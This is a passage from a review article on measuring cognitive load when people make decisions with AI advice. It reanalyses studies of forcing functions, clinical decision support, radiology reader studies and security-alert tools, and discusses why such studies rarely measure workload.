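Forcing functions reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on meals with wrong advice than participants without AI. Performance over all the meals did not improve. The difficulty ratings were almost the same as with immediate advice, so if people thought harder, the ratings didn't show it. Difficulty may have been the wrong thing to ask about, since having to wait 30 seconds doesn't make a meal any harder to judge. Each rating also covered nine meals with correct advice and only three with wrong advice, so extra effort on those three could easily have had little effect on the rating.

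Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people overrelied less in the designs they found more difficult. The averages of 2.86 and 2.84 don't support this. The claim rests on a correlation in which people who rated the task as more difficult found the right ingredient more often when the AI was wrong and less often when it was right. We would expect this if some people ignored the AI, because they would do all the work themselves and would miss its good advice as well as avoid its bad advice.

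The writing study mentioned earlier, by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), applied forcing functions to longer AI output. Its 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had no forcing function. A second had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a third had to imagine the most important step failing or changing, and a fourth did both. After each task, participants answered five of the six NASA-TLX questions, leaving out physical demand, on a five-point scale.

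Average load did not differ significantly between the four groups (H = 2.99, p = 0.39). H comes from the Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares ranked ratings, and it is larger when the groups' ratings differ more. H was 73.21 when the five tasks were compared. Much of that difference seems to come from the warm-up, a 45-word library notice that people found less demanding than every other task. Only one pair of the other four tasks differed significantly. The questionnaire was evidently sensitive enough to detect the difference between a very short text and a long one, but a brief exercise about a plan is a much smaller change.

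Participants in the three forcing-function groups also rated the exercise itself. Identifying an assumption seemed less demanding than doing both exercises (p = 0.01), but the test apparently treated each person's five ratings as coming from five different people. Its statistic was 28,576.5, whereas the maximum with one rating per person would be 45 × 59 = 2,655, because the two groups compared had 45 and 59 people. A test that accounted for the repeated ratings would probably give a larger p-value.

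Ghosh and colleagues overstate both findings when they conclude that the assumptions exercise was the most effective at reducing overreliance and did not increase load. Overreliance was significantly lower with the assumptions exercise than with the what-if exercise, but not significantly lower than with no forcing function. In a model that adjusts for tasks and personal traits, people who did the assumptions exercise were less likely to judge the output accurately than people with no forcing function (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). The difference in load was not significant, but that doesn't show that the exercise added no load.

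### Need for cognition

People who enjoy thinking might find the same task less demanding, or they might think harder about it. Buçinca and colleagues split participants in half by need for cognition, or how much they enjoy thinking. The lower half rated the task more difficult (3.10 against 2.62). This doesn't necessarily mean they worked harder, because someone who dislikes mental effort may call a task difficult after doing very little of it.

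Among the half of participants who enjoyed thinking more, forcing functions cut the share who chose the AI's wrong ingredient from 77 to 57 percent. In the other half, the share fell from 50 to 37 percent, but this drop was not statistically significant. The two reductions differ by only 7 points, with a standard error of roughly 11 points based on the published standard errors. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that one half benefited more, although Buçinca and colleagues take results like these as evidence that forcing functions mainly help people who already enjoy thinking.

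The higher overreliance in the upper half also looks strange, because with immediate advice both halves were about equally bad at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong (8 and 9 percent). The lower half followed the AI less often only because they made more mistakes of their own. A low overreliance rate can therefore reflect carelessness rather than independent judgment.

In Cau and Spano's study, need for cognition had no significant effect on accuracy either, and the load result described earlier seems to rule out a gap as large as the 0.48 points in the meal study. Cau and Spano suggest that judging loans may have been complex enough to hide the trait's influence, or that the trait doesn't predict much about AI-assisted decisions. Vasconcelos and colleagues also didn't find the effect they expected in their maze experiments. For now, researchers have more reason to measure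 the trait as a background variable than to design separate screens for high and low scorers.

### What the non-significant results mean

The groups in Kornowicz's study were too small to show that load was equal. People who saw only the evidence scored 2.8 points higher on load than people without AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about −1.5 to 7.1, calculated from the means and standard deviations. When Kuo and colleagues made everyday tasks harder, scores rose by between 3 and 13 points, so Kornowicz could have missed a similar increase. The sample of 375 was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but one screen of evidence may well have a smaller effect.

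The meal study is more informative. Ratings on its five-point question were 0.8 points lower with immediate advice than with no AI, so the question could detect some differences. The difference between immediate advice and forcing functions was close to zero, and the standard errors make an increase of more than about 0.3 points unlikely. Forcing functions therefore probably didn't make the task feel much more difficult. The researchers didn't ask participants about effort, so we don't know whether they put in more.

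For the writing study, the scale and the design could both be responsible. Everyone rated all five tasks and could compare them, but each person in the main experiment tried at most one forcing function. The exercises may also have affected people in opposite ways, which the group averages would hide. In Ghosh and colleagues' interviews with 12 other participants, one person said the assumptions exercise made it easier to focus, while another said the what-if exercise was more mental work than expected.

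None of these studies reports an equivalence test, so none has direct evidence that load was equal.

### Findings that recur and findings from one study

Several studies, including the meal study, found that decisions felt easier with AI advice. Sun and colleagues found lower reported load when the advice was correct, and Praveen and Sasvihalli found that decisions felt easier with advice in one of their two pairs of tasks. Kornowicz found no drop in reported load, perhaps because the AI was not much better than the participants, so its advice gave them little reason to stop thinking.

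Studies also repeatedly find that low load doesn't guarantee a good decision. In Cau and Spano's study, the loan that people most often got wrong was among those they found easiest. In the meal study, people with immediate advice found the task easier than people without AI but did far worse when the AI was wrong. High load isn't a reliable sign of careful checking either, since Zhang and colleagues found more overreliance when EEG indicated high workload.

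The task has also affected load more clearly than the interface has, both in the writing study and in the negotiation experiment described earlier. This is partly because researchers vary tasks more than interfaces.

Other findings each rest on a single study. Only Cau and Spano found lower load ratings with high AI confidence, although the slower diagnoses in the breast cancer study fit this result. Herm's ranking of explanation types and the benefit of simplifying curves also need to be replicated with other tasks and people. The counterfactual result is most worth retesting, because counterfactuals may have made people work harder on wrong predictions and catch more of them.

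## What load measurements show about professionals using AI

Most participants in these experiments were volunteers who had never done the job and were not accountable for their mistakes. Studies with clinicians, radiologists and security analysts test people who know the work, though often not under their normal working conditions.

### How professionals differ from volunteers

What people already know affects how much load an AI can save them. In *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025), 13 people classified alerts about possible attacks on a computer network. Only one had used an intrusion detection system before. When an AI picked out the relevant information for each alert, their accuracy rose from 65 to 87 percent, but their average score on the Klepsch load questionnaire hardly changed (3.53 without the AI, 3.36 with it). An expert who already knows which information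 matters would probably gain less from the same help.

Accountability changes the consequences of a mistake. A volunteer who misjudges a loan loses a few pence, while a clinician who misses a suicide risk may lose a patient and face an inquiry. Professionals should therefore check more, according to the cost-benefit account. But they may do some of that checking for the record, which adds effort without catching many errors.

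Professionals also work long shifts and rarely finish one case before the next arrives. *Radiologist burnout* (2026) describes workloads that have grown dramatically over two decades, and urgent stroke and trauma scans that interrupt other work. A radiologist who returns to a scan after an interruption has to reconstruct what they already ruled out. A clear AI summary could help more here than in a quiet laboratory, but an AI alert could interrupt the radiologist again.

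A study can recruit professionals and still lack these conditions. The kidney specialists and obstetricians discussed below judged anonymised cases of past patients in a quiet office, so no patient depended on their answers.

### Lower reported load among clinicians

In *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 131 practitioners who assess new patients at nine NHS talking-therapy services in England. Some of their patients had referred themselves through Limbic Access, a chatbot that asks about symptoms, infers the most likely problems and sends the practitioner a structured report. Others had come through a GP, a phone call or an ordinary form, usually with only brief notes. Each practitioner rated both kinds of assessment from memory, covering the previous 30 days.

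The researchers used five NASA-TLX items, leaving out physical demand, and averaged them on a scale from 0 to 6. Mean load was 3.5 with the AI's report and 3.9 with ordinary referral information, a statistically significant difference. Practitioners reported less mental demand, less time pressure and fewer negative feelings with the report. Their effort ratings did not differ significantly, although the paper's discussion lists effort among the ratings that fell.

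The survey can't show that the AI caused the difference. Nobody assigned patients to the chatbot at random, and people who choose to type their symptoms into one may be easier to assess. Everyone rated the AI-supported assessments first and the ordinary ones second, from memory. The survey also compared having a detailed report with having very little information, so a plain questionnaire without AI might have helped as much. Some of the researchers are affiliated with Limbic, the company that makes the tool, which is another reason to want independent replication.

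For their "task performance" score, Mircea and colleagues had practitioners rate how easy they found it to prepare, assess risk, identify a diagnosis and so on. The largest gains were in feeling prepared and finishing on time. The study did not measure decision quality, and a practitioner could feel just as well prepared if the report wrongly suggested social anxiety for a patient with panic disorder.

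*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* describes a small controlled experiment with 16 participants. Most were doctors, and a few were nurses or trainees. Those in nephrology estimated patients' risk of dying within a year, and those in obstetrics estimated the risk of premature birth. Each participant judged five patients using AICare and five using a static summary of the same kind of records. AICare displays a predicted risk over time, the factors behind it and a written recommendation.

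The clinicians felt less burdened and more confident with AICare, but there was no clear evidence that they were right more often. Their average raw TLX was 41.6 with AICare and 47.5 without it (p = 0.023), and their confidence rose significantly, from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale. Time per patient was about the same, at 118 seconds with AICare and 113 without it among the 12 people with usable recordings. The researchers compared accuracy only for the eight participants at one hospital, who got 29 of 40 patients right with AICare and 25 of 40 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

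AICare also had interactive charts of the patient's history, which the static summary lacked. One resident found its trend lines intuitive, whereas tables took effort to read. The charts alone might have reduced load by as much. A better control would keep the charts and remove only the AI's output. The sample is hardly larger than that of Cai and colleagues, who tested an AI image-search tool with 12 physicians in 2019.

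### Load and accuracy in security alerts

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) describes a study, presented in December 2025, in which 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students classified 16 simulated alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. An AI made a recommendation for every alert. Each participant saw four types of explanation, each for four alerts.

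| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | NASA-TLX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence display with optional reasoning | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

Participants found the confidence display the least demanding, but they made their least accurate decisions with it. Ten of them (42 percent) said they glanced at it but rarely inspected the details, so its low load score may partly reflect a lack of checking. More load didn't always mean more accuracy, though. The display with optional reasoning was significantly less demanding than the counterfactuals, and participants were at least as accurate with it.

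The study had no condition without AI, so it can't show whether the AI reduced or increased the analysts' load. Rajhans also doesn't separate the results for correct and incorrect recommendations, so it's unclear whether the counterfactuals helped people catch errors or persuaded them to follow good advice. The study doesn't report separate load scores for analysts and students either. This matters because, according to Rajhans, beginners tended to trust the written reasoning too much, while professionals preferred explanations they could examine or adjust.

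### Where radiologists look

In a reader study, radiologists interpret the same images with and without AI. Two recent ones also tracked where the radiologists looked.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) is the stronger of the two studies. Twelve breast-screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The AI marked suspicious regions and scored them from 1 to 100. With the AI, the radiologists were better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without (the AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97). They also looked at the cancers for longer (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4) and fixated on less of the breast (9.5 percent instead of 11.1). Reading time did not change significantly.

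Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is true as long as the AI marks the right places. If it misses a cancer, a radiologist who examines less of the rest of the breast is less likely to find it. In AuntMinnie's radiology news report *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, the researchers raise the possibility of automation bias, or deferring too much to the AI. Real screening also contains far fewer cancers, and a radiologist who sees hundreds of normal mammograms in a row may search differently.

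Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in a pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*. Three radiologists read 180 images with boxes that supposedly came from an AI, and again without boxes at least two weeks later. When a box correctly marked a lesion, they found the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and looked at more of the lungs. The researchers describe this as finding quickly and verifying thoroughly.

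Verification may not account for all the extra time, because everyone read the images with boxes first. By the second session they had practised the task and may have remembered some images. The readers also differed widely, which the averages don't show. On the 12 healthy images with a false box, one radiologist accepted eight of the boxes, while the other two accepted one each. The radiologist who accepted eight was also by far the fastest, with a median of about five seconds per image in the main analysis.

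### Writing notes and making decisions

Much of the evidence that AI reduces clinicians' load comes from studies of tools that listen to an appointment and draft the medical note. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies, of which 13 tested such tools. Only three tested decision support, and three tested radiology AI.

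Hudson, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Cognitive Load*, had 40 clinicians write notes as usual in one clinic session and with the note-writing tool Abridge in another, in random order. The clinicians rated effort, mental demand and time pressure, each converted to a 100-point scale. The ratings totaled 221.2 with the usual process and 118.2 with Abridge. The paper reports a 60.7 percent difference, which is the drop divided by the average of the two totals. As a share of the usual-process total, the drop was 46.6 percent, which is still very large, though one author is an executive at the company that makes Abridge.

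A fall in documentation load is weak evidence about the effort of judging advice. By the time clinicians write a note, they have usually examined the patient and formed a view, and the remaining work is remembering, phrasing and typing. The AI can do most of that without contributing to the diagnosis. Clinicians still have to check the draft, but they can compare it with a conversation they have just had. When an AI gives them a diagnosis, they have to work out whether it is true, and may have nothing similar to compare it with. Hudson and colleagues also did not measure errors in the notes, so clinicians who signed the drafts unread would have counted as a success.

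Results for decision support are much more mixed. Gong and colleagues describe a simulation in which 44 doctors and nurses reported less workload with a digital guide to blood transfusion than with a paper one (57.1 against 64.5). In a children's emergency department, average workload rose from 43 to 57 after the hospital introduced AI alerts for sepsis. A tool for detecting prostate cancer on MRI scans made no significant difference to radiologists' TLX scores, although reading took longer, at least for complex cases (23.1 minutes instead of 15.7). A TLX score may not reflect the extra work done by someone who works at the same intensity for seven more minutes.

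Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on decision support and radiology AI as very low. An average over all 21 studies would mostly reflect note-writing, so a hospital shouldn't rely on that average when buying a diagnostic tool.

### From analysis to checking

AI can save one kind of work and create another. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion in a working security operations centre. The companion gathers evidence about each alert from several systems, which analysts previously had to do themselves, and drafts a report. The analyst makes the decision. This should save a good deal of repetitive searching, but an analyst who didn't do the search doesn't know what it missed and has to decide whether to look again.

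Suppose an analyst spends eight minutes gathering evidence and four minutes judging it. With the AI, gathering takes one minute, judging still takes four, and checking the AI's report takes five. The total falls from 12 minutes to 10, but half of that time now goes to checking, which the analyst didn't have to do before. If the analyst skips the check, the task takes only five minutes and the tool looks more successful. This is another reason to ask separately about the effort of checking, and to count the planted errors that people find.

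Gong and colleagues treat this burden of verification as a hypothesis, which seems right because none of the studies they reviewed measured it with a validated instrument. The rise in workload after the sepsis alerts fits the hypothesis, but frequent interruptions could also explain it.

The AICare study recorded what clinicians did on the screen. Senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve more often than juniors did and switched more often between past trends and current values. With AICare, seniors took longer (132 seconds, compared with 114 without it) and juniors took less time (75 seconds, compared with 111), but neither change was significant. The researchers conclude that seniors tested the AI's logic, while juniors used the AI to structure their thinking.

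That is plausible, but the recordings cover only three juniors, and it is unclear who counts as a junior. The paper defines juniors as people with at most five years' experience. Five people in its participant list meet that definition, but its workload analysis includes seven juniors.

AI can also shift effort from one case to another. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), an AI labelled 56.7 percent of examinations as normal. Radiologists spent a mean of 39 seconds on these and 67 seconds on the rest. They spent longest, a median of 99 seconds, on "safety net" cases, where the AI prompts radiologists to reconsider an examination they had judged to be clear. The paper gives no reading times for radiologists working without AI, so some of the difference may arise because the AI labels easy cases as normal.

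The researchers analysed a scenario in which a clinic's radiologists stopped reading the examinations labelled normal. On these figures, total reading time would fall by about 43 percent, but the average remaining examination would take 67 seconds, compared with 51 seconds across all examinations. Radiologists would have fewer easy cases between hard ones. *Radiologist burnout* adds that reading many normal images helps radiologists remember what normal anatomy looks like, so the remaining cases might also become harder to judge.

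### Fatigue, practice and loss of skill

The AICare sessions lasted 60 to 75 minutes, including about ten minutes of training. Sessions this short can't show whether a tool that feels helpful in the morning still helps at the end of a shift, when checking its advice takes more effort and accepting it is tempting. Researchers could test this by collecting ratings at set times during real shifts and comparing days with and without the AI. *Radiology AI Lab* (Paalvast, Sevenster and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory that records radiologists' gaze, heart rate and facial expressions as they use AI. Continuous recordings like these could help show when effort changes, although it is often hard to distinguish mental effort from stress.

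Load measured in a first session can be misleading. Learning an unfamiliar screen takes effort that will disappear with practice, so the tool may look more demanding than it is. Or people may check a new tool carefully at first and later stop. Load would fall over the following months in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers need to know whether users still catch the AI's errors.

When use is voluntary, the average load in a longer study can fall because people who find the tool tiring give it up, even though nobody's work has become easier. The security centre's analysts could choose whether to use the companion during its four-month trial. Gong and colleagues note that studies of note-writing tools also rely mainly on volunteers who adopted the tools early, and seldom follow them for more than three months. Researchers should keep collecting ratings from people who stop using a tool.

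Loss of skill is the hardest effect to see because AI assistance can mask it. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when AI assistance is withdrawn. The AICare researchers worry that junior clinicians who accept its conclusions will not develop their own judgment, but their study had only one session and could not test this. A direct test would have clinicians judge comparable cases without AI before they start using it and again a year later, alongside colleagues who never used it. If the AI users' accuracy fell or their effort rose relative to their colleagues', the tool that reduced their load would also have weakened their skill.

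## How rarely studies measure load, and why

Cau and Spano state that studies of AI-assisted decisions rarely measure cognitive load, and cite Steyvers and Kumar in support. The claim is probably true, but the article they cite doesn't establish it.

### Where the claim comes from

Steyvers and Kumar write that current evaluations rely on simple measures, such as overall accuracy and decision turnaround time, and that these measures give only a limited view of how people decide. They cite no source for this and don't count how many studies measured load. They describe their article as a synthesis of selected findings rather than a systematic review, and they restrict it to performance, so it would naturally discuss accuracy and time whatever else the studies measured.

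To count how often studies measure load, we need a defined set of studies and a record of what each one measured. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* covers 105 articles and records the task, the AI system and the order in which the person and the AI act, but not which outcomes the researchers measured. Gong and colleagues looked for workload studies in healthcare and found only six about decision support or radiology AI. That seems very few, but they didn't count the studies of such tools that left workload out, so we can't calculate what share measured it.

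### Five of 44 experiments with experts

In *Effectiveness of AI-based decision support systems in work environment*, Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield (2024) looked for controlled experiments, published since 2018, in which professionals made work decisions with the help of AI. They kept 44 experiments, with 2,034 participants in total, from more than 8,600 records.

Five of the 44 experiments list workload among their outcomes, while eight list people's confidence in their decisions. The five had 12, 5, 7, 7 and 12 participants, for a total of 43, or about 2 percent of everyone in the review.

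Most of the experiments (39) compared working with AI to working without it. Of these, 38 measured performance, including 16 that measured accuracy and 14 that measured time. Only three measured workload. The groups in the table overlap.

| Group of experiments | Number | Measured workload |
|---|---|---|
| All | 44 | 5 |
| Compared AI with no AI | 39 | 3 |
| In medicine | 40 | 3 |
| In aviation | 2 | 2 |
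| In a laboratory | 27 | 4 |
| Online | 10 | 1 |

The search by Buschmeyer and colleagues should have favoured studies of load, because its terms included "stress", "mental" and words ending in "load". But they also took 13 experiments from an earlier review of AI for chest scans, and all 13 measured only performance. Without those, the share that measured workload rises from 11 percent (5 of 44) to 16 percent (5 of 31). Few studies measure load either way, though the exact share depends on which studies a reviewer includes.

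Nearly all the experiments in the count are medical, the newest date from 2023, and Buschmeyer and colleagues excluded lay participants, so we can't use it to estimate how often researchers measure load in online experiments like the loan and meal studies. The count also leaves out interviews in which experts described their effort in their own words, because such comments are hard to compare between studies.

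Buschmeyer and colleagues call the effect of AI on experts' load unclear because so few experiments tested it. In two of the three that compared load with and without AI, by Cai and colleagues (2019) and Min Hun Lee and colleagues (2020), participants reported significantly less mental effort with AI, but their frustration did not differ significantly. Both experiments compared AI with a conventional information system, so they don't show how AI compares with unaided work.

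The third experiment, by Duchevet and colleagues (2022), had seven pilots and found no significant difference in reported workload, but in debriefings participants said that the AI had freed them to concentrate on what mattered to them. A within-subject comparison of seven people has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. The three experiments had only 24 participants in total, so the effect on workload remains unclear.

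### Workload in interface research

Interface researchers often measure workload. Kuo and colleagues cite a review by Juyoung Lee and others, which found that 522 CHI conference papers from 2006 to 2024 used the NASA-TLX, or 5.41 percent of all CHI papers from the period. In 2024 alone, the share was nearly 10 percent.

These percentages are no higher than the 11 percent among experiments with experts, but that doesn't mean there is no gap, because the denominators are very different. The CHI figure is a share of all papers, including interview studies, design proposals and others that never gave anyone a task to rate. It also counts only the NASA-TLX, whereas the figure from Buschmeyer and colleagues counts any measure of workload and includes only controlled experiments. If, say, 40 percent of the 2024 CHI papers had compared people's performance on tasks, and only those papers used the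 NASA-TLX, then about a quarter of them would have used it. The 40 percent is made up, so the quarter is not a finding, but it shows how much the comparison depends on the denominator.

The two sets also overlap, because some of the 522 papers are about AI-assisted decisions. For example, Kuo and colleagues list the experiment by Cai and colleagues among CHI papers that used the NASA-TLX.

Workload scores help interface researchers compare designs. Kuo and colleagues mention a 1994 study that used the NASA-TLX to compare scrollbars with added sound. In such a study, people do the same task with each design, and the less demanding design is usually better. Error rates may not differ much, because most people can operate any scrollbar. According to Babaei and colleagues, researchers use workload scores both to refine a design early on and to compare finished versions.

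Researchers who study AI advice usually test whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone, which Steyvers and Kumar call complementarity. This test requires scoring the person, the AI and the pair on the same scale. Accuracy works for all three, but an AI has no mental workload, so a load score can't be part of the comparison. People also make many mistakes in these tasks, so accuracy alone will often give researchers a result to report.

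Kuo and colleagues note that some scholars suspect using the NASA-TLX has become something of an academic tradition. If so, habit may explain both why interface researchers measure workload so often and why another field leaves it out. The scale's popularity doesn't prove that interface researchers have thought harder about load.

### Testing the reasons for the gap

None of these authors explains why experiments on AI advice omit measures of load, but they mention drawbacks of particular instruments, such as the equipment that sensors require. The reasons below are inferences from those drawbacks or from how researchers design their studies. The 44 experiments can be used to test some of them.

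Online recruitment explains why a study has no pupil measurements, but not why it has no workload ratings. Kuo and colleagues say that physiological measures need specialised equipment that is not widely accessible, and that researchers don't agree on which signals are the most reliable. Researchers can still ask participants to rate their workload online, which is how Kuo and colleagues collected all their NASA-TLX ratings. Measurement was also rare in the laboratory, where sensors were at least possible. Of the 44 experiments, 27 took place in a laboratory, and only four of those measured workload in any way.

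**Questionnaire length.** Pahr and Di Bartolomeo say the full NASA-TLX, with its pairwise comparisons, may have been cumbersome in the past but is easy to run with current study software. The raw version, which omits these comparisons, took 81 seconds in their study. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2020), three physicians looked for pneumonia in 387 chest X-rays, which took an average of 9,900 seconds without AI and 6,060 with it. A raw TLX after each round would have added 162 seconds, or about 1 percent of the total reading time.

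Rating every X-ray, at five seconds each, would have added about 65 minutes, or 24 percent, and few hospitals would give up that much of a doctor's time. Rating every tenth X-ray would have taken about six and a half minutes. Length is therefore a good reason not to ask about every case in a long experiment, but neither length nor cost can explain the absence of a single rating item that takes a few seconds.

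Researchers have not agreed on an instrument for measuring workload, because they disagree about what kind of thing it is. Babaei and colleagues quote Xie and Salvendy's earlier remark that "nobody seems to know what mental workload is". Some researchers treat workload as something real that we can't observe directly, like intelligence, and that every measure detects imperfectly. On that view, different measures should largely agree. Others treat it as a convenient summary of whatever a particular scale records, in which case a NASA-TLX score and a physiological score mean different things and researchers should not substitute one for the other.

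That uncertainty could well put off a researcher who has to defend the choice of measure to reviewers, but interface researchers face the same uncertainty and still measure load. The NASA-TLX had more than 19,000 citations when Babaei and colleagues wrote their critique.

Researchers may not measure cognitive load because neither a rise nor a fall would clearly be a good result. People may put in more effort because they are confused or because they are checking carefully.

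Uncertainty about whether a tool should raise or lower load may well matter for experiments on explanations and forcing functions. In most of the 44 experiments with experts, though, the intended direction is clear. Buschmeyer and colleagues say that AI support is meant to reduce experts' cognitive load, and they phrase their research question as how AI "improves" it. If an unclear direction were the main obstacle, we would expect researchers to measure load much more often with tools meant to reduce it.

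**Null results.** Studies of load often find no significant difference, as the experiments on forcing functions and evidence did, and this might discourage researchers from measuring it. But more of the experiments in the review by Buschmeyer and colleagues measured confidence than workload, even though null results are common for confidence too. Three experiments compared experts' confidence with and without AI, and all three found it about the same. Another five found that adding or changing an explanation made no difference to confidence. Null results were less common for load, since three of the five experiments that measured it found a significant difference in reported effort.

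The true rate of measurement could still be higher than 5 in 44, because some researchers may have collected load ratings, found no effect and left the ratings out of the paper. The published results would then also overstate how likely AI is to affect load. Comparing registered plans with the published papers would show how often this happens.

Researchers may not measure load because they think decision time already shows how hard people worked. Two of the 44 experiments suggest that it doesn't. In an experiment by Min Hun Lee and colleagues, five therapists reported less effort with AI but were no faster. In one by Pushparaj and colleagues (2023), 12 air traffic controllers decided faster when the AI's advice came with an explanation. They rated their workload about the same, but physiological data indicated that their load was significantly higher when they had explanations. A researcher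 who had only the times would have missed the therapists' reduced effort and might have concluded that explanations made the controllers' work easier.

Both samples are tiny, and the controllers' physiological data could reflect something other than load. It is unclear whether many researchers treat time as a substitute for measuring load. Hospitals care about minutes per scan for their own sake, and Buschmeyer and colleagues classify time as a measure of efficiency.

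The best-supported explanation for why studies rarely measure cognitive load is that researchers measure what earlier studies in their field measured. Many of the 44 experiments report accuracy, sensitivity, specificity or AUC, which engineers also report when they test an AI model on its own. Medical researchers used sensitivity and specificity to evaluate diagnostic tests long before they evaluated AI, so machine learning is not the only source of these measures.

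Both aviation experiments measured workload, but only 3 of the 40 medical ones did, and at least two of those three appeared in publications on human-computer interaction. If the five experiments that measured workload were scattered at random among the 44, both aviation experiments would be among them only about once in 95 times. Nobody predicted this pattern, and it rests on two studies, so it needs checking in a larger set. But it fits the history of the subject, since research on mental workload began with pilots. Habit would explain the difference between fields, and also why researchers don't add even a single question about workload.

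### The case against measuring load every time

Some studies don't need a load measure. In an experiment by Laursen and colleagues (2023), physicians had a limited time to find every mention of bleeding in a patient's record. Seven of them found 45 percent of the mentions on their own and 93 percent when an AI highlighted relevant phrases. They always worked without the AI first, so practice may account for part of the gain. A hospital that wants to miss fewer bleeds would learn something from a load rating, but the rating probably wouldn't change its decision about whether to use the AI.

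Measuring load with repeated questions or secondary tasks can also change how people behave. A low score can easily be misused as evidence that a tool works when people have merely stopped checking it.

Small samples are perhaps the best argument for leaving load out. Of the 44 experiments, 21 had seven or fewer participants, and five had only two. Buschmeyer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recruiting experts. Three doctors who each read 387 X-rays provide a lot of data on accuracy, but if they fill in a questionnaire once per condition, the researchers have only three pairs of load scores. One doctor who finds the software irritating could determine the result. Three doctors may not be typical, which also weakens the accuracy results, but the researchers can at least estimate each doctor's accuracy well.

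These are good arguments against making a workload questionnaire compulsory. They are much weaker when researchers claim that an AI relieves people, because that is a claim about load. An experiment that measures only accuracy and time can't support it, however large the experiment is.

### What accuracy can hide

The main reason to measure load is that, as Kuo and colleagues note, people may keep their error rate low on a demanding task by working excessively hard. Suppose participants judge 75 percent of loans correctly with each of two screens, but rate their effort at 4 out of 9 with one and 6 with the other. Over 20 loans, the difference may not matter. But a loan officer who judges a hundred applications a day with the second screen might be exhausted by the afternoon and start accepting the AI's predictions without checking them. A half-hour experiment would not show the resulting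 drop in accuracy, but the effort ratings would give some warning of it.

Total effort can also rise when decisions get faster. In an experiment by Finck and colleagues (2022), four neuroradiologists judged whether head scans were normal. With AI, their accuracy rose from 96.6 to 99.1 percent and their average time per scan fell from 65.1 to 54.9 seconds. If a hospital used the time saved to schedule more scans, each radiologist could go from about 55 scans an hour to about 66. Effort per scan would then have to fall by about 16 percent to keep total effort per hour the same. The study didn't measure load, so we don't know whether effort per scan fell at all.

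Similar accuracy can also hide a change in how people use the advice. Kiani and colleagues (2020) had 11 pathologists classify liver cancers, half of them with help from an AI that was right about 84 percent of the time. Average accuracy was 89.8 percent without AI and 91.4 percent with it, not a significant difference. But compared with working without AI, the pathologists were significantly more accurate when its advice was right and significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Researchers can find that problem without a load measure by splitting the results by whether the advice was correct, but they can't tell whether the pathologists barely looked at the slides with wrong advice or studied them carefully and were persuaded. An effort rating for each slide would help distinguish the two. Pathologists who barely looked might benefit from having to answer before seeing the advice, while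 those who looked carefully probably need better evidence about when the AI is wrong.

The last of the five experiments with a workload measure shows why researchers need to measure both load and accuracy. Lee and Chew (2023) gave seven therapists AI assessments of how well patients moved during rehabilitation exercises. The therapists found the task less effortful and less frustrating with explanations based on important features than with counterfactuals. But with counterfactuals, they rejected the AI's wrong outputs in 19 percent more cases, though they were also 10 percent less likely to agree with its correct outputs and took 21 seconds longer on average. Lee and Chew would have favored the feature-based explanations if they had measured only load, and measuring only performance would have led them to prefer the counterfactuals without knowing how much more tiring they were, which matters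 to a therapist who uses them all day.

Measuring load will become harder to avoid if designers build the kind of AI that Steyvers and Kumar recommend, which estimates a person's workload and adjusts its output accordingly. Such a system might shorten its explanations when it estimates that a loan officer is overloaded. To check the estimate, designers would have to compare it with a separate measure of the officer's load.
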